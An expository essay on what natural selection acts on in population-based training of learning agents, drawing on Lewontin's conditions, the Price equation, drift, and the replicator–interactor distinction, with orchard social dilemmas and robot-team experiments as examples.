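# What natural selection acts on when populations of learning agents are trained

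## What is trained, scored and copied when a population of agents learns?

Natural selection occurs when some members of a population leave more descendants than others because of how they differ, so that later generations come to resemble the members that did well. Darwin described it for organisms, and biologists have since argued over whether it acts on genes, organisms or whole groups. A version of this dispute arises in computer science, where researchers train populations of artificial agents. In some of these projects, a program regularly overwrites weak agents with copies of strong ones, which looks like selection. But the agents also learn between rounds of copying, play in teams, and have parts that a program can copy separately, so it is not obvious what selection acts on or how much of the improvement in training comes from it.

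### Agents and their parameters

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual definitions, in which the agent is whatever learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step the agent observes all or part of the environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a number called the reward. An episode is a bounded series of time steps, such as a single game of 1,000 steps, after which everything resets. An agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode.

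A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, write it as $\pi(a \mid o)$, the probability of taking action $a$ after observing $o$. In the work discussed here, a neural network computes the policy, and its output depends on its weights. A large language model has billions of weights. A parameter set, usually written $\theta$, is all the weights of one network at one moment.

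Training changes $\theta$. In one common family of methods, the program lets the agent play, estimates from the record how the expected return $J$ would respond to a small change in each weight, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that raises it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla J(\theta)$$

This is a gradient update. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. It is a hyperparameter, a training setting that the gradient updates don't change, so a person or another program has to choose it. Another hyperparameter is the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. Most algorithms try to maximize a discounted return, in which a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37, and a reward 500 steps ahead by less than 0.01.

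A checkpoint is a saved set of parameters together with the settings needed to resume training from it. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) keep each model's weights, hyperparameters and optimiser state (the optimiser is the program that carries out the gradient updates). Restoring a checkpoint continues an old agent, while copying it makes a second agent that starts out behaving exactly as the first one did but can then diverge from it.

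### Two timescales

A population is a set of agents that a program trains in parallel, and a team is the set of agents that it places together in one episode. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), the population had 50 agents and each team had five. Fifty agents can form more than two million different teams of five, so under random matching the same five agents were unlikely to play together twice.

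In the training run, a program drew five agents and put them into one of 500 copies of a game running in parallel. The five played for 1,000 steps. The program computed gradient updates for the networks from stretches of play at most 100 steps long, then drew new teams and started again. On this fast timescale, every network changes many times without any network replacing another.

Meanwhile the program kept a running score for each agent. After the agent's $n$-th episode, with return $R^n$, the score became

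$$F^n = (1 - \nu)F^{n-1} + \nu R^n, \qquad \nu = 0.001.$$

The score reflected roughly the last thousand episodes, so a single lucky game hardly moved it. The slow process could act on an agent only after the agent had played through a burn-in period of four million steps (4,000 full episodes). In this process, the program copied the weights of high-scoring agents over those of low-scoring ones and raised or lowered hyperparameters such as the learning rate by 20 percent. The copies kept whatever the originals had learned. Wang and colleagues call this Lamarckian, after the pre-Darwinian theory that offspring inherit what their parents acquired in life.

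Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced the copying scheme in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). They named it population-based training (PBT) and described the result as a "two-timescale learning system". They point out that the score used for copying can differ from the quantity that the gradient updates optimize, although the two should be correlated. In the run just described, the gradient updates discounted future reward by a factor of 0.99 per step, whereas the score was the undiscounted total for the episode. An apple picked in the last minute of the game therefore counted fully in the score, which governs the slower process of copying, but for almost nothing in a gradient update made at the start.

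Xu and colleagues apply population-based training to eight language models and separate training from selection even more cleanly. The models learn from rewards on one set of problems, and the program decides which models to copy by testing them on another set, which has only 229 items for the puzzle benchmark. They note that population-based training has seen little use on language models so far. Most of the evidence about it comes from games.

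Both groups call the score "fitness", but in biology fitness is the expected number of offspring. In the method of Xu and colleagues, a model that trails the best one by less than a set margin keeps its own weights, so two models can have different scores and leave the same number of copies. A score is therefore fitness in the biological sense only where it determines how many copies a model leaves.

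### An orchard that fast picking ruins

This is puzzling mainly because what rewards an agent does not always reward its team. The hard cases are social dilemmas, in which each member does better by acting selfishly but all do worse when everyone does. The standard example in this literature is an orchard, where agents walk around a grid and get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Picked apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, but once a patch is bare, nothing grows there until the next episode.

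*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) gives exact regrowth probabilities for one version of the game. A picked apple regrows with probability 0.025 per step if at least three apples remain within a radius of two, 0.005 if two remain, 0.001 if one remains and 0 if none remain. The average wait is thus 40 steps with three or more apples nearby, 200 with two and 1,000 with one.

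As a simplified case, suppose that leaving that last apple alone would bring a team of five agents $V$ apples in total before the episode ends, shared equally. An agent that picks the apple now gets 1, and an agent that leaves it gets $V/5$. Picking is better for the agent when $V$ is below 5 but worse for the team when $V$ is above 1, so their interests conflict when $V$ is between 1 and 5. (If the agent can't rely on the others to leave the apple, waiting is worth even less.) For an agent alone in the orchard, both thresholds are 1 and the dilemma disappears. Perolat and colleagues found that a single agent did learn to harvest sustainably.

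When several agents learned together, their harvest fell before it recovered. For about 900 episodes, the agents of Perolat and colleagues wandered, picked the apples they came across, and left the orchard in good condition. Then they learned to gather efficiently and depleted it. At the low point, the orchard was bare about 500 steps into the game, and the agents gathered less than half as many apples per episode as at the start of training, when they moved at random. The harvest recovered from around episode 1,500 because the agents learned to hit one another with a beam that removed a player for 25 steps, which left fewer pickers at any one time.

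The agents in that experiment learned independently and none were copied, so selection among agents isn't needed to explain the collapse. The same is true of newer systems. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models from several families, trained on social dilemmas by ordinary reinforcement learning, ended up playing greedily in every game tested.

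In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), McKee, Gemp and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, again in teams of five, on a patchy version of the orchard. The collective return averaged 587.6 when the agents had purely selfish preferences and 1,552.7 when the researchers had built in a strong preference for the others' reward.

### The candidates

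At least six kinds of thing in such systems might be what selection acts on:

- a parameter set, since each gradient update puts a slightly different one in the place of the last;
- a checkpoint, which a program can copy over another checkpoint;
- a reward module, a separable part of an agent that computes an internal reward and adds it to the reward from the environment (Wang and colleagues copied these separately from the policies);
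- a team, which has a return of its own, the sum of its members' returns, even if it lasts for only one episode;
- a whole population, such as the populations of 30 that McKee and colleagues compared with one another;
- a line of released models, in which developers build later models from earlier ones.

Describing something as evolving does not establish that natural selection acts on it. *EVOCHAMBER* (2026), for instance, describes a system of cooperating agents that evolves at the individual, team and population levels. At the team level, the system assembles three agents for each task and learns which way of working together suits them. This seems closer to good management than to reproduction.

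Something is scored when it receives a number and changed when its parameters are altered, and both can happen to something that never leaves a copy. It is selected when it leaves more or fewer copies than its rivals because of some difference from them.

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) draws part of this distinction when it places evolution at the level of replicators (the things that get copied, such as genes) and reinforcement learning at the level of the agent. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) train a language model to work as a small company, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. These roles all run on the same weights and differ only in their instructions and in what they have read so far. The company earns one collective reward, which is used in gradient updates to the shared weights. So the team is scored and the network is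 trained, but the method has no step in which one team or network replaces another. Zarov and colleagues remark that the weights function "like a gene pool", because successful roles are reinforced. The comparison is loose, since a gene pool holds many copies of rival variants and here there is only one set of weights.

### Copying by own return and by team return

Changing what is copied, and whose score decides it, can reverse the behaviour that a run produces. In Wang and colleagues' orchard game, agents that had no reward module and were copied according to their own returns levelled off at a team total of about 400 apples per episode, which is what five agents get by picking as fast as they can. When all five players shared one reward module, and the program copied modules according to the team's total return, the team harvested far more. This result is suggestive, but it does not isolate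 the effect of the copying rule, because the comparison runs that gave each agent its own module also changed whose return decided which modules spread.

*Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) describes an older, cleaner test. In simulation, teams of ten small robots pushed tokens to one side of an arena. A robot could move a small token alone and earned 1 point for it. A large token needed at least two robots and earned 1 point for every team member, including those that had not helped. The robots did not learn during their lives. Their neural networks changed only between generations, through mutation and recombination. Each condition had 20 runs, each with 100 teams and 300 generations.

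In the relevant conditions, the ten robots in a team had different networks. The program either picked parents by their own points or picked teams by their total points and then drew parents at random from those teams. The task and the kind of network were the same under both rules. Robots bred by their own points collected mostly small tokens, while robots bred by team points collected mostly large ones.

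A large token adds one point to every robot in the team, so the robots that push it gain no advantage over their teammates, whereas a small token puts its carrier one point ahead. Large tokens are worth more when teams are compared, because each adds ten points to the team's total and a small token adds one. When every robot in a team had the same network, the rule made no significant difference to performance, because the program copied the same network whichever robot it picked.

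Waibel and colleagues also changed how points were shared halfway through a run, while still choosing which robots to breed by their individual points. For the first 300 generations, the two robots that moved a large token received 5 points each, and the robots collected mostly large tokens. After that, all ten team members shared the 10 points equally. By generation 500 the robots were collecting mostly small tokens, and the teams' performance had fallen significantly.

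Copying by team score does not necessarily make better teams. In the main comparison, the two kinds of mixed team did not differ significantly in total points, even though they earned them in opposite ways. Waibel and colleagues attribute the weak performance of team selection in mixed teams to inefficiency, because a good network can be in a bad team and vice versa, so the team's total is a poor guide to which networks to copy. Rollins and Schrum (2017), in *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity*, evolved teams of predators to catch scripted prey, a cooperative task, and got better results from rewarding individual behaviour than from rewarding team behaviour.

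## What conditions must hold for natural selection to act on something?

When Waibel and colleagues bred their robots, the robots' networks differed, a program copied some networks more often than others, and the offspring resembled their parents. This is easy to recognise as selection. Systems whose agents also learn are harder to judge, so an explicit list of conditions helps. Biologists and philosophers most often cite the list by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who published more than one version of it.

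### Lewontin's conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

- individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation);
- individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness);
- parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more (heritable fitness).

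In *Adaptation*, Lewontin (1978) kept variation and differential reproduction as conditions but changed the inheritance condition. Offspring must resemble their parents in the trait itself, such as height, more than they resemble other individuals, but they need not inherit their parents' reproductive success.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows why the change matters. In his example, tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, but in the next generation everyone leaves the same number. The population has become taller even though fitness was not heritable. This is evolution by natural selection under the later wording but not under the 1970 wording. The same could easily happen with trained agents. A policy might win only against weak opponents and lose its advantage once copies of it have replaced them.

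Neither version mentions genes or requires the individuals to be organisms, although the 1978 version refers to individuals within a species. In 1970, Lewontin noted that offspring could just as well resemble their parents because of culture. He also described experiments in which bare RNA molecules evolved in a test tube. When the mixture contained a chemical that interfered with copying, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both took 1.0 minute.

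The individuals don't have to compete for anything either. If two strains of bacteria divide at different speeds, the faster one will make up a growing share of the population even when there is more than enough food for both.

Godfrey-Smith sees no theoretically important difference between natural and artificial selection, so a trained population can qualify even though a program decides which agents to copy. Learning also changes the agents between copying events, pushing them in a particular direction. In his view, selection can still act on variation that already tends to be useful, though it may then explain less of the outcome.

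### Heritability and the Price equation

Heritability measures how well a parent's trait predicts the trait of its offspring. It is the slope of the straight line that best fits a graph with each parent's value on the horizontal axis and its offspring's average value on the vertical axis. If the slope is 1, a parent that is ten centimetres taller than another has offspring that are, on average, ten centimetres taller than the other's. If the slope is 0.5, the average difference between the offspring is five centimetres, and if it is 0, the parents' heights don't predict their offspring's heights. Geneticists also define heritability as a share of genetic variance, but the slope can be used even where there are no genes.

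The Price equation shows how heredity and reproduction combine. Let $z$ be an individual's value of a trait, $w$ the number of offspring it leaves, and $\Delta z$ the difference between its offspring's average value and its own. A bar marks an average over the parents, as does $E$. The mean among the offspring is $E(w(z + \Delta z))/\bar{w}$, because a parent with twice as many offspring counts twice. Subtracting the parents' mean $\bar{z}$ and rearranging gives

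$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

The covariance term is positive when individuals with high values of the trait leave more offspring than individuals with low values. It gives the change that would occur if every offspring matched its parent exactly. The other term, the transmission change, is the average difference between parents and their offspring, weighted by the number of offspring each parent leaves.

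Suppose four policies cooperate at rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, for a mean of 0.50, and a program makes 0, 1, 1 and 2 copies of them, respectively. The table shows how the copies behave if copying is exact, if each copy's rate is halfway between its parent's rate and the old mean, and if copies don't resemble their parents at all.

| Parent's rate | Copies | Exact copying | Halfway back | No resemblance |
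|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| **New mean** | | **0.65** | **0.575** | **0.50** |

The covariance term is 0.15 in all three cases, because the same parents leave the same numbers of copies. The transmission change is 0 with exact copying, −0.075 when copies fall halfway back to the population mean, and −0.15 when there is no resemblance. The heritabilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the total change in this example is the heritability times 0.15. Breeders use a rule of this form to predict how much a herd will respond to selection.

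Learning is part of the transmission change. If the program copies the policies exactly and each copy then learns to cooperate 0.1 more often, the mean rises to 0.75, and selection accounts for 0.15 of the 0.25 increase. A rising average in a training run is weak evidence of selection because it could come entirely from learning. To separate the two, a researcher needs to know which agent each copy came from and how each behaved before and after learning.

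The equation is only an accounting identity. It holds for any numerical trait and any link between ancestors and descendants, so people can also apply it to learning algorithms or split it into one part for teams and another for their members.

### Cases that break the conditions

Lewontin claimed in 1978 that his principles were necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection. Godfrey-Smith collects counterexamples to both claims.

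The timing of reproduction is a problem for the claim that natural selection requires different variants to leave different numbers of offspring. Suppose two types of cell always split into two offspring of their own type, but type A splits every day and type B every two days. After four days, a single A has become 16 cells and a single B has become four. Natural selection clearly favors type A, even though every cell leaves exactly two offspring.

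Godfrey-Smith traces the problem to Lewontin's wording, which describes a simplified world where a whole generation reproduces at once and is then replaced by the next. Annual plants such as basil come close to this, but most organisms don't. One remedy is to compare growth rates, which in the example are factors of 2 and about 1.41 per day. This doesn't work for sexual organisms, whose types also produce one another, but it should work for checkpoints, which a program can copy without mixing them. Selection could then still act on two agents that leave the same number of copies, because one might leave its copies sooner.

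A population can have variation, heredity and differences in reproduction and still not change, because children can differ from their parents in ways that offset the differences in reproduction. Brandon, another philosopher of biology, devised an example about wealth, which Godfrey-Smith works out with 12 people, four at each of three wealth levels. The richest four have six children between them, the middle four have four and the poorest four have two. Two of the richest group's children drop to the middle level, and two of the middle group's children drop to the bottom. Wealth varies, richer parents have more children, and heritability is about three quarters, but the next generation again has four people at each level.

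The same thing can happen with exact copying if learning changes the trait in the opposite direction from selection. In the example of the four policies, if every copy learns to cooperate 0.15 less often than its parent, the slope of offspring on parent is still 1 and the cooperative policies still leave more copies, but the mean stays at 0.50. In the orchard, where learning tends to make agents greedier, selection could favor restraint without any visible rise in it.

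Heritability can also mislead because it averages over all parents, including those that hardly reproduce. In another of Godfrey-Smith's examples, three short individuals and two of three tall ones leave one offspring each, all of the same height as their parent. The third tall individual leaves seven offspring, of which four are tall and three short. On average, tall parents have more offspring than short parents, and their offspring are taller. But the new generation is still half tall and half short, because the parent with the most offspring is the one whose offspring resemble it least. One response is to weight each parent by its number of offspring when measuring heritability, but this mixes fitness into what was supposed to be a separate ingredient.

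Selection for an intermediate value creates another difficulty. Suppose individuals of medium height leave the most offspring, some short and some tall, while short and tall parents have offspring of their own height. Heritability can be 1 and fitness can differ, yet each generation looks like the one before. The covariance term is zero because neither tall nor short individuals have an overall advantage. In a sexual version, the medium individuals carry two different variants of a gene, and mating keeps producing short and tall offspring. The 1970 wording then correctly predicts no change, because fitness is not heritable, whereas the later wording wrongly predicts change.

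Samir Okasha, whose work on the Price equation Godfrey-Smith discusses, proposes replacing Lewontin's requirements on fitness and heredity with the single requirement that parents with more offspring tend to have offspring with higher (or lower) values of the trait. He argues that both of Lewontin's requirements can hold without this one if the parents with many offspring are not the ones whose offspring resemble them. Godfrey-Smith objects that Okasha's requirement could hold even if all the parents had the same value of the trait, and it would then be odd to say that selection acted on it.

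Some biologists would say that selection did occur in several of these populations but produced no response. Brandon, for example, argues in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* that selection does not require heritable variation. The current version treats the disagreement as partly one of vocabulary. In a "focused" sense, selection is only the part in which some variants out-reproduce others. In a "capacious" sense, it is the full cycle, including inheritance. When the copies of the four policies don't resemble their parents, selection in the focused sense is as strong as ever, but it can't make later agents more cooperative. Explaining how a population of agents came to behave as it does requires the full cycle.

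### Drift

The hardest cases are those in which a population changes by accident. Biologists call this drift. Brandon points out that the condition that different variants leave different numbers of offspring does not say why they do, so drift can satisfy it. (Lewontin himself remarked in 1978 that some individuals will always leave more offspring by sheer chance.)

Brandon describes two genotypes of a plant that grow equally well in any given soil. Their seeds scatter at random over a field where some patches contain lead, which stunts the plants. By chance, more seeds of one genotype land on the lead, so that genotype leaves fewer offspring. The plants vary, they pass on their genotypes, and the genotypes leave different numbers of offspring, but selection has not favoured either genotype.

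The usual reply is that fitness is the expected number of offspring given an individual's traits and environment, not the actual number. Under this definition, the two genotypes have the same fitness, so Lewontin's condition of differential fitness fails, as it should. Brandon (2005), in *The Difference Between Selection and Drift*, defines selection as differential reproduction due to differences in expected fitness, and drift as deviation from the expected result.

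He illustrates this with an urn that holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back before drawing the next. If every ball is equally likely to be drawn, the expected result is two of each colour, but this happens in only 37.5 percent of trials. A difference in fitness is like making the red paint sticky, so that each draw has a 75 percent chance of being red. The expected result is then three red and one black, which happens in about 42 percent of trials. Selection and drift are usually both present, and strong selection leaves less room for drift without removing it. Drift is impossible only when every individual is either certain to be picked or certain not to be.

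Under this definition, the number of copies each of the four policies left isn't enough to separate selection from drift. They left 0, 1, 1 and 2 copies, and the covariance term was 0.15. If the expected number was 1 for each policy, the whole 0.15 is drift. If the expected numbers were 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5, half of it is selection and half is drift. Unlike most biologists, researchers who train agents can restart the run from the same checkpoints many times with different random numbers and see whether the same policies keep leaving the most copies.

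Drift is likely to be substantial where populations are small and scores are noisy. Xu and colleagues used eight language models and a test of 229 puzzles. On such a test, two models that each had an even chance of solving every puzzle would often differ by four or five percentage points by luck alone. Sparing models whose scores are close to the best one should reduce drift, and so should averaging scores over about a thousand episodes, as Wang and colleagues did.

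Expected fitness also depends on what one averages over. The current Stanford entry discusses a case where warm and cold years are equally likely, and one type of organism leaves six offspring in warm years and four in cold years, while another type does the reverse. Someone who calculates expected fitness given this year's weather will call this year's change selection, while someone who averages over the weather can call it drift. The same choice arises for agents whose success depends on which teammates or maps they happen to get.

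Godfrey-Smith doubts that comparing actual with expected numbers of offspring is enough, because the expected number can come about by accident. A strong agent might lose a copy to a software fault, gain one through a lucky game, and end up with the expected number. He prefers a causal test, in which selection acts on a trait only if differences in that trait are part of the reason some individuals leave more offspring than others.

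This requirement also deals with hitchhiking, in which a useless trait spreads because its bearers also have a useful one. This is a serious possibility for trained agents because copying a checkpoint copies all its weights at once. If the best navigators in a population also happen to be cooperative, cooperation will spread along with navigation. The covariance between cooperation and number of copies will be positive, and it may stay positive every time the run is repeated. To find out whether selection acts on cooperation, a researcher would have to change how often an agent cooperates, while changing its other abilities as little as possible, and see whether the number of copies changes.

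Godfrey-Smith concludes that no single formula can both predict change and cover every case of natural selection. His formula for prediction is stricter, and assumes separate generations and heredity without directional bias. His looser formula defines natural selection as change in a population due to variation that causes different rates of reproduction and that offspring inherit. The looser formula suits the study of a finished training run because it is used to identify the cause of a change that has already happened. It excludes populations that stay the same, even if selection keeps them that way.

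### Selection and sieves

Suppose a researcher trains 50 agents, tests them and deletes all but the best five. The average score goes up because of real differences between the agents. This process is a sieve, meaning that it discards members of a fixed collection without producing new ones. Godfrey-Smith calls the biological equivalent culling, and he does not count it as evolution by natural selection on its own, because nothing reproduces.

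The Price equation does not distinguish a sieve from selection. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter from a later textbook by Godfrey-Smith, notes that a descendant in the equation can simply be the ancestor itself, still present at a later time. If the program keeps only the policies that cooperate at rates of 0.6 and 0.8, then $w = 1$ for these and $w = 0$ for the others. The covariance term, divided by $\bar{w}$, is 0.2, which matches the rise in the mean rate from 0.50 to 0.70. But the sieve can never raise the mean above 0.8, the highest rate in the original collection, and it can reach 0.8 only by discarding every policy with a lower rate.

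In the early twentieth century the geneticist Hugo de Vries argued that natural selection is "only a sieve", since it can act on a variant only after something else has produced it. Godfrey-Smith replies in the textbook that selection also multiplies the successful variants, which affects what can arise next. Many complicated traits need several changes that build on one another. When more individuals in a population already have the earlier changes, there are more chances for the next one to occur in one of them.

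For instance, suppose a population of 100 contains one individual of type X, and a useful new type Y can arise only from X, with a chance of one in a thousand per X in each round. The chance of getting Y in the next round is 0.1 percent. If selection first raises the number of Xs to 50, the chance is nearly 5 percent. A sieve that removes the other 99 individuals raises X's share of the population to 100 percent, but the chance of getting Y stays at 0.1 percent because there is still only one X. The chance that a new trait arises therefore depends on the number of Xs, whatever their share of the population.

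In population-based training, the program replaces weak agents with copies of strong ones, so the number of strong agents rises, and the copies then learn and vary separately. Picking the best of several finished runs adds no agents and gives the winner no new chances to improve. If developers then train several new agents from the winner, the winner has descendants, and the next round of testing can start with agents that already have the traits that made it win.

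## Is the unit of selection what gets copied or what meets the environment?

When a program replaces a weak agent with a strong one, it copies the strong agent's file of weights because an agent running on those weights did well in a game. The unit of selection could be either the file or the agent playing the game. Lewontin's conditions don't determine which, since they require only individuals that vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Biologists faced the same ambiguity with genes and organisms, and the vocabulary they developed for it applies to trained agents fairly well, though not completely.

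### Replicators and vehicles

When deer reproduce, each fawn gets a new mixture of half of each parent's genes, so the genes last over many generations, but no deer is ever copied. Still, if fast deer escape their predators and leave more fawns than slow ones, most people would say that selection acts on the deer.

The biologist Richard Dawkins built a general account on this in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). He uses "replicator" for anything that gets copied, whether or not it is a gene. A vehicle is a fairly discrete thing, such as a deer, that houses replicators and helps to preserve and spread them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) explains, Dawkins gives replicators three basic properties:

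- longevity, which means that a structure survives for a long time in the form of copies, even though no single molecule does;
- fecundity, or the production of many copies;
- copying fidelity, or the accuracy of those copies.

How long a stretch of DNA lasts depends on how accurately it is copied. If each round of copying had a 1 percent chance of altering the stretch, it would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 rounds intact. If the chance of alteration were 0.01 percent, its chance of surviving intact would be about 99 percent.

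Sex also breaks up long stretches of DNA. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange segments, and the longer a stretch is, the more likely an exchange is to cut through it. This is why Dawkins settles on short stretches, which he calls genes. He accepts that the whole genome can be a replicator in a species that reproduces without sex. He still excludes the organism, because changes to its body, such as a deer going lame, don't pass to its offspring.

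Dawkins also distinguishes germ-line replicators, which could have an endless line of descendants, from dead-end replicators. DNA in a chicken's egg is a germ-line replicator, while DNA in the chicken's wing is a dead-end one. He calls a replicator active if it influences its own chances of being copied, and passive if it has no effect on the organism. He is most interested in active germ-line replicators because he expects the world to fill up with adaptations that preserve them.

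None of this requires a replicator to copy itself unaided. DNA needs elaborate molecular machinery, much as a printed page needs a photocopier.

### Why Hull dropped the word "vehicle"

Dawkins gave vehicles less and less importance. He held that adaptations are always for the good of replicators, and in 1994 he wrote that he had coined the term "vehicle" "not to praise it but to bury it". The philosopher David Hull thought both roles mattered, and his 1980 definitions treat neither as secondary.

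In Hull's scheme, a replicator passes on its structure directly when it is copied. An interactor meets its environment as a cohesive whole, and what happens to it there causes some replicators to be copied more than others. The deer is an interactor because whether it escapes or dies determines whether its genes reach another generation. Hull added a third term, lineage, for the chain of ancestors and descendants that changes as a result. Evolution happens to this chain rather than to any individual deer.

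Hull had two reasons for replacing "vehicle". The word suggests something passive that genes ride in and steer, whereas interactors are active, as when an animal runs from danger. It also implies that replicators always produce their vehicles through development from embryo to adult, which is specific to genes and organisms. Some stretches of DNA spread because of what the DNA molecule itself does. Transposons, for example, can insert themselves elsewhere in a genome. Such a sequence can be both replicator and interactor, but it would be strange to call it its own vehicle.

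The biologist Ernst Mayr objected that interaction is hardly conspicuous when selection works by eliminating individuals. But Hull's definition doesn't require interaction to be conspicuous. A moth sitting unnoticed on a tree trunk is interacting with its environment in Hull's sense, because its colour affects whether a bird eats it.

### Four questions about one moth

"What is the unit of selection?" can mean at least four things. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd separates them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005):

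- What interacts with the environment so that copying becomes unequal?
- What gets copied?
- What benefits from the process?
- What carries the adaptations that result?

The peppered moth, which has light and dark forms, shows how the two answers can differ. When soot darkened the tree trunks in industrial areas, birds caught more of the light moths, and the dark form became common. The interactor is the individual moth, and the replicator is the gene variant that makes its wings dark.

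The beneficiary depends on what "benefit" means. For Dawkins, the ultimate beneficiary is the line of gene copies, because it survives in the long run and its genes start the chain of causes that leads to dark wings. If only long-term survival counts, the lineage of moths could also be the beneficiary. The individual moth is not the beneficiary on either view, because it dies within the year.

Biologists use "adaptation" in two senses. If an adaptation is any trait that selection has made more common, dark wings are an adaptation, and the moth carries it. Lloyd argues that if an adaptation must be a new piece of good design, the moth case contains none, because dark moths already existed and only became more numerous. She contrasts them with Darwin's finches, whose beaks changed over many rounds of selection until their shapes fell outside the original range of variation.

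These differences caused decades of confusion about group selection. In 1962 the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their breeding for the good of the population. The biologist George Williams replied in 1966 that a trait can benefit a group without having evolved for that reason. A herd of fast deer may lose few members to predators, but if speed evolved because it helped individual deer escape, the herd's safety is a side effect. Many biologists took this as a case against group selection in general. Lloyd points out that Williams's argument bears mainly on group adaptations, which are traits that evolved for the good of the group. Even without such traits, groups can still be interactors, with some contributing more to later generations than others. By 1987 John Maynard Smith, another leading critic of group selection, acknowledged that the term had caused "some semantic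 confusion".

### Bookkeeping and causes

Gene frequencies can record the result of selection on almost anything. If fast deer leave more fawns, genes for speed become more common, and a biologist can assign those genes a higher fitness. Some biologists argued that this is always possible, so the simplest view is that all selection acts on single genes. Sober and Lewontin (1982), in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection*, replied that a method of recording selection need not show what causes it.

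Their main case is heterozygote advantage, in which individuals with two different variants of a gene do better than those with two copies of either one. Sickle-cell disease is the standard example. Where malaria is common, people with one usual variant (A) and one sickle variant (S) have some protection from it, people with two As lack this protection, and people with two Ss have a severe blood disease.

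Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chances of surviving to adulthood are 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.1 for SS. If people mate at random and a fraction $q$ of all the copies in the population are S, then any given copy is paired with an S with probability $q$ and with an A with probability $1-q$. The average fitness of each variant is therefore

$$w_S = (1-q)(1) + q(0.1) = 1 - 0.9q$$

$$w_A = (1-q)(0.9) + q(1) = 0.9 + 0.1q$$

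| Share of S | Fitness of S | Fitness of A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.991 | 0.901 | S spreads |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.91 | no change |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.95 | S declines |

The gene-level figures correctly predict what will happen to S. But as S spreads, it changes from the fitter variant to the less fit one, even though the survival chances of all three kinds of people stay the same. The figures change only because S is more often paired with another S.

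When S is at 10 percent, the two variants have equal average fitness, so the averages don't reveal any selection. Selection is still strong, but it acts on pairs of variants. Among newborns, 81 percent are AA, and a tenth of them die, while 1 percent are SS, and nine tenths of them die. Random mating then produces the same proportions of newborns in the next generation.

Sober and Lewontin conclude that in such cases the gene-level fitnesses are artifacts of the calculation. They argue that a cause should push in a consistent direction, and that S does not. Paired with an A, S raises the chance of survival from 0.9 to 1, but paired with another S, it lowers the chance from 1 to 0.1. Their argument still allows for selection on single genes in cases such as meiotic drive, where a gene gets into more than half of an animal's eggs or sperm at the expense of its partner. There, the gene itself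 is the interactor.

Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher defended the gene-level view in *The Return of the Gene* (1988) by treating the other variant in the pair as part of a gene's environment. When the other variant is A, S has a fitness of 1 and A has 0.9. When it is S, S has a fitness of 0.1 and A has 1. These numbers don't change as S spreads, and the gene-level account now shows selection even when S is at 10 percent, as two opposed pressures that cancel out.

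Biologists already accept this kind of dependence on context for organisms. Dark wings help a moth in sooty woods and harm it in clean ones, and biologists still count wing colour as a cause of survival. Sterelny and Kitcher go further and claim that selection has no single true target, so a biologist can correctly describe the same process in terms of genes or organisms.

Lloyd rejects this last step. A biologist must discover that people with different pairs survive at different rates before knowing to divide a gene's environment according to its partner. The gene-level account therefore depends on causal information about interactors, which it was supposed to do without. A defender can answer that how biologists arrived at a description doesn't affect whether it is true.

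Neither side needs to defend the simple averages in the table, which don't show the deaths that explain why the frequencies stay constant. The two sides still disagree about whether two descriptions that predict the same changes can differ in how well they capture the causes. Okasha argues, in a related debate about groups and relatives, that they can. This seems right at least for the averages. They predict correctly as long as mating stays random, but they would fail if people began to choose partners by genotype, whereas the survival chances of the three kinds of people would still apply.

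### The weight file and the agent at play

When an agent is copied, the file of weights is the obvious candidate for the replicator. The candidate for the interactor is the running policy, meaning the network as it observes and acts during an episode. The running policy, not the stored file, picks the apples, and its return affects which file the program copies next. When the episode ends, the agent's position in the orchard and anything in the network's short-term memory disappear.

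One file can run in many games at once, much as identical twins share a genome. If the program loads a temporary copy to play a game and then discards it, that copy is a dead-end replicator, like the DNA in a chicken's wing. The stored copy is a germ-line replicator because it can have descendants.

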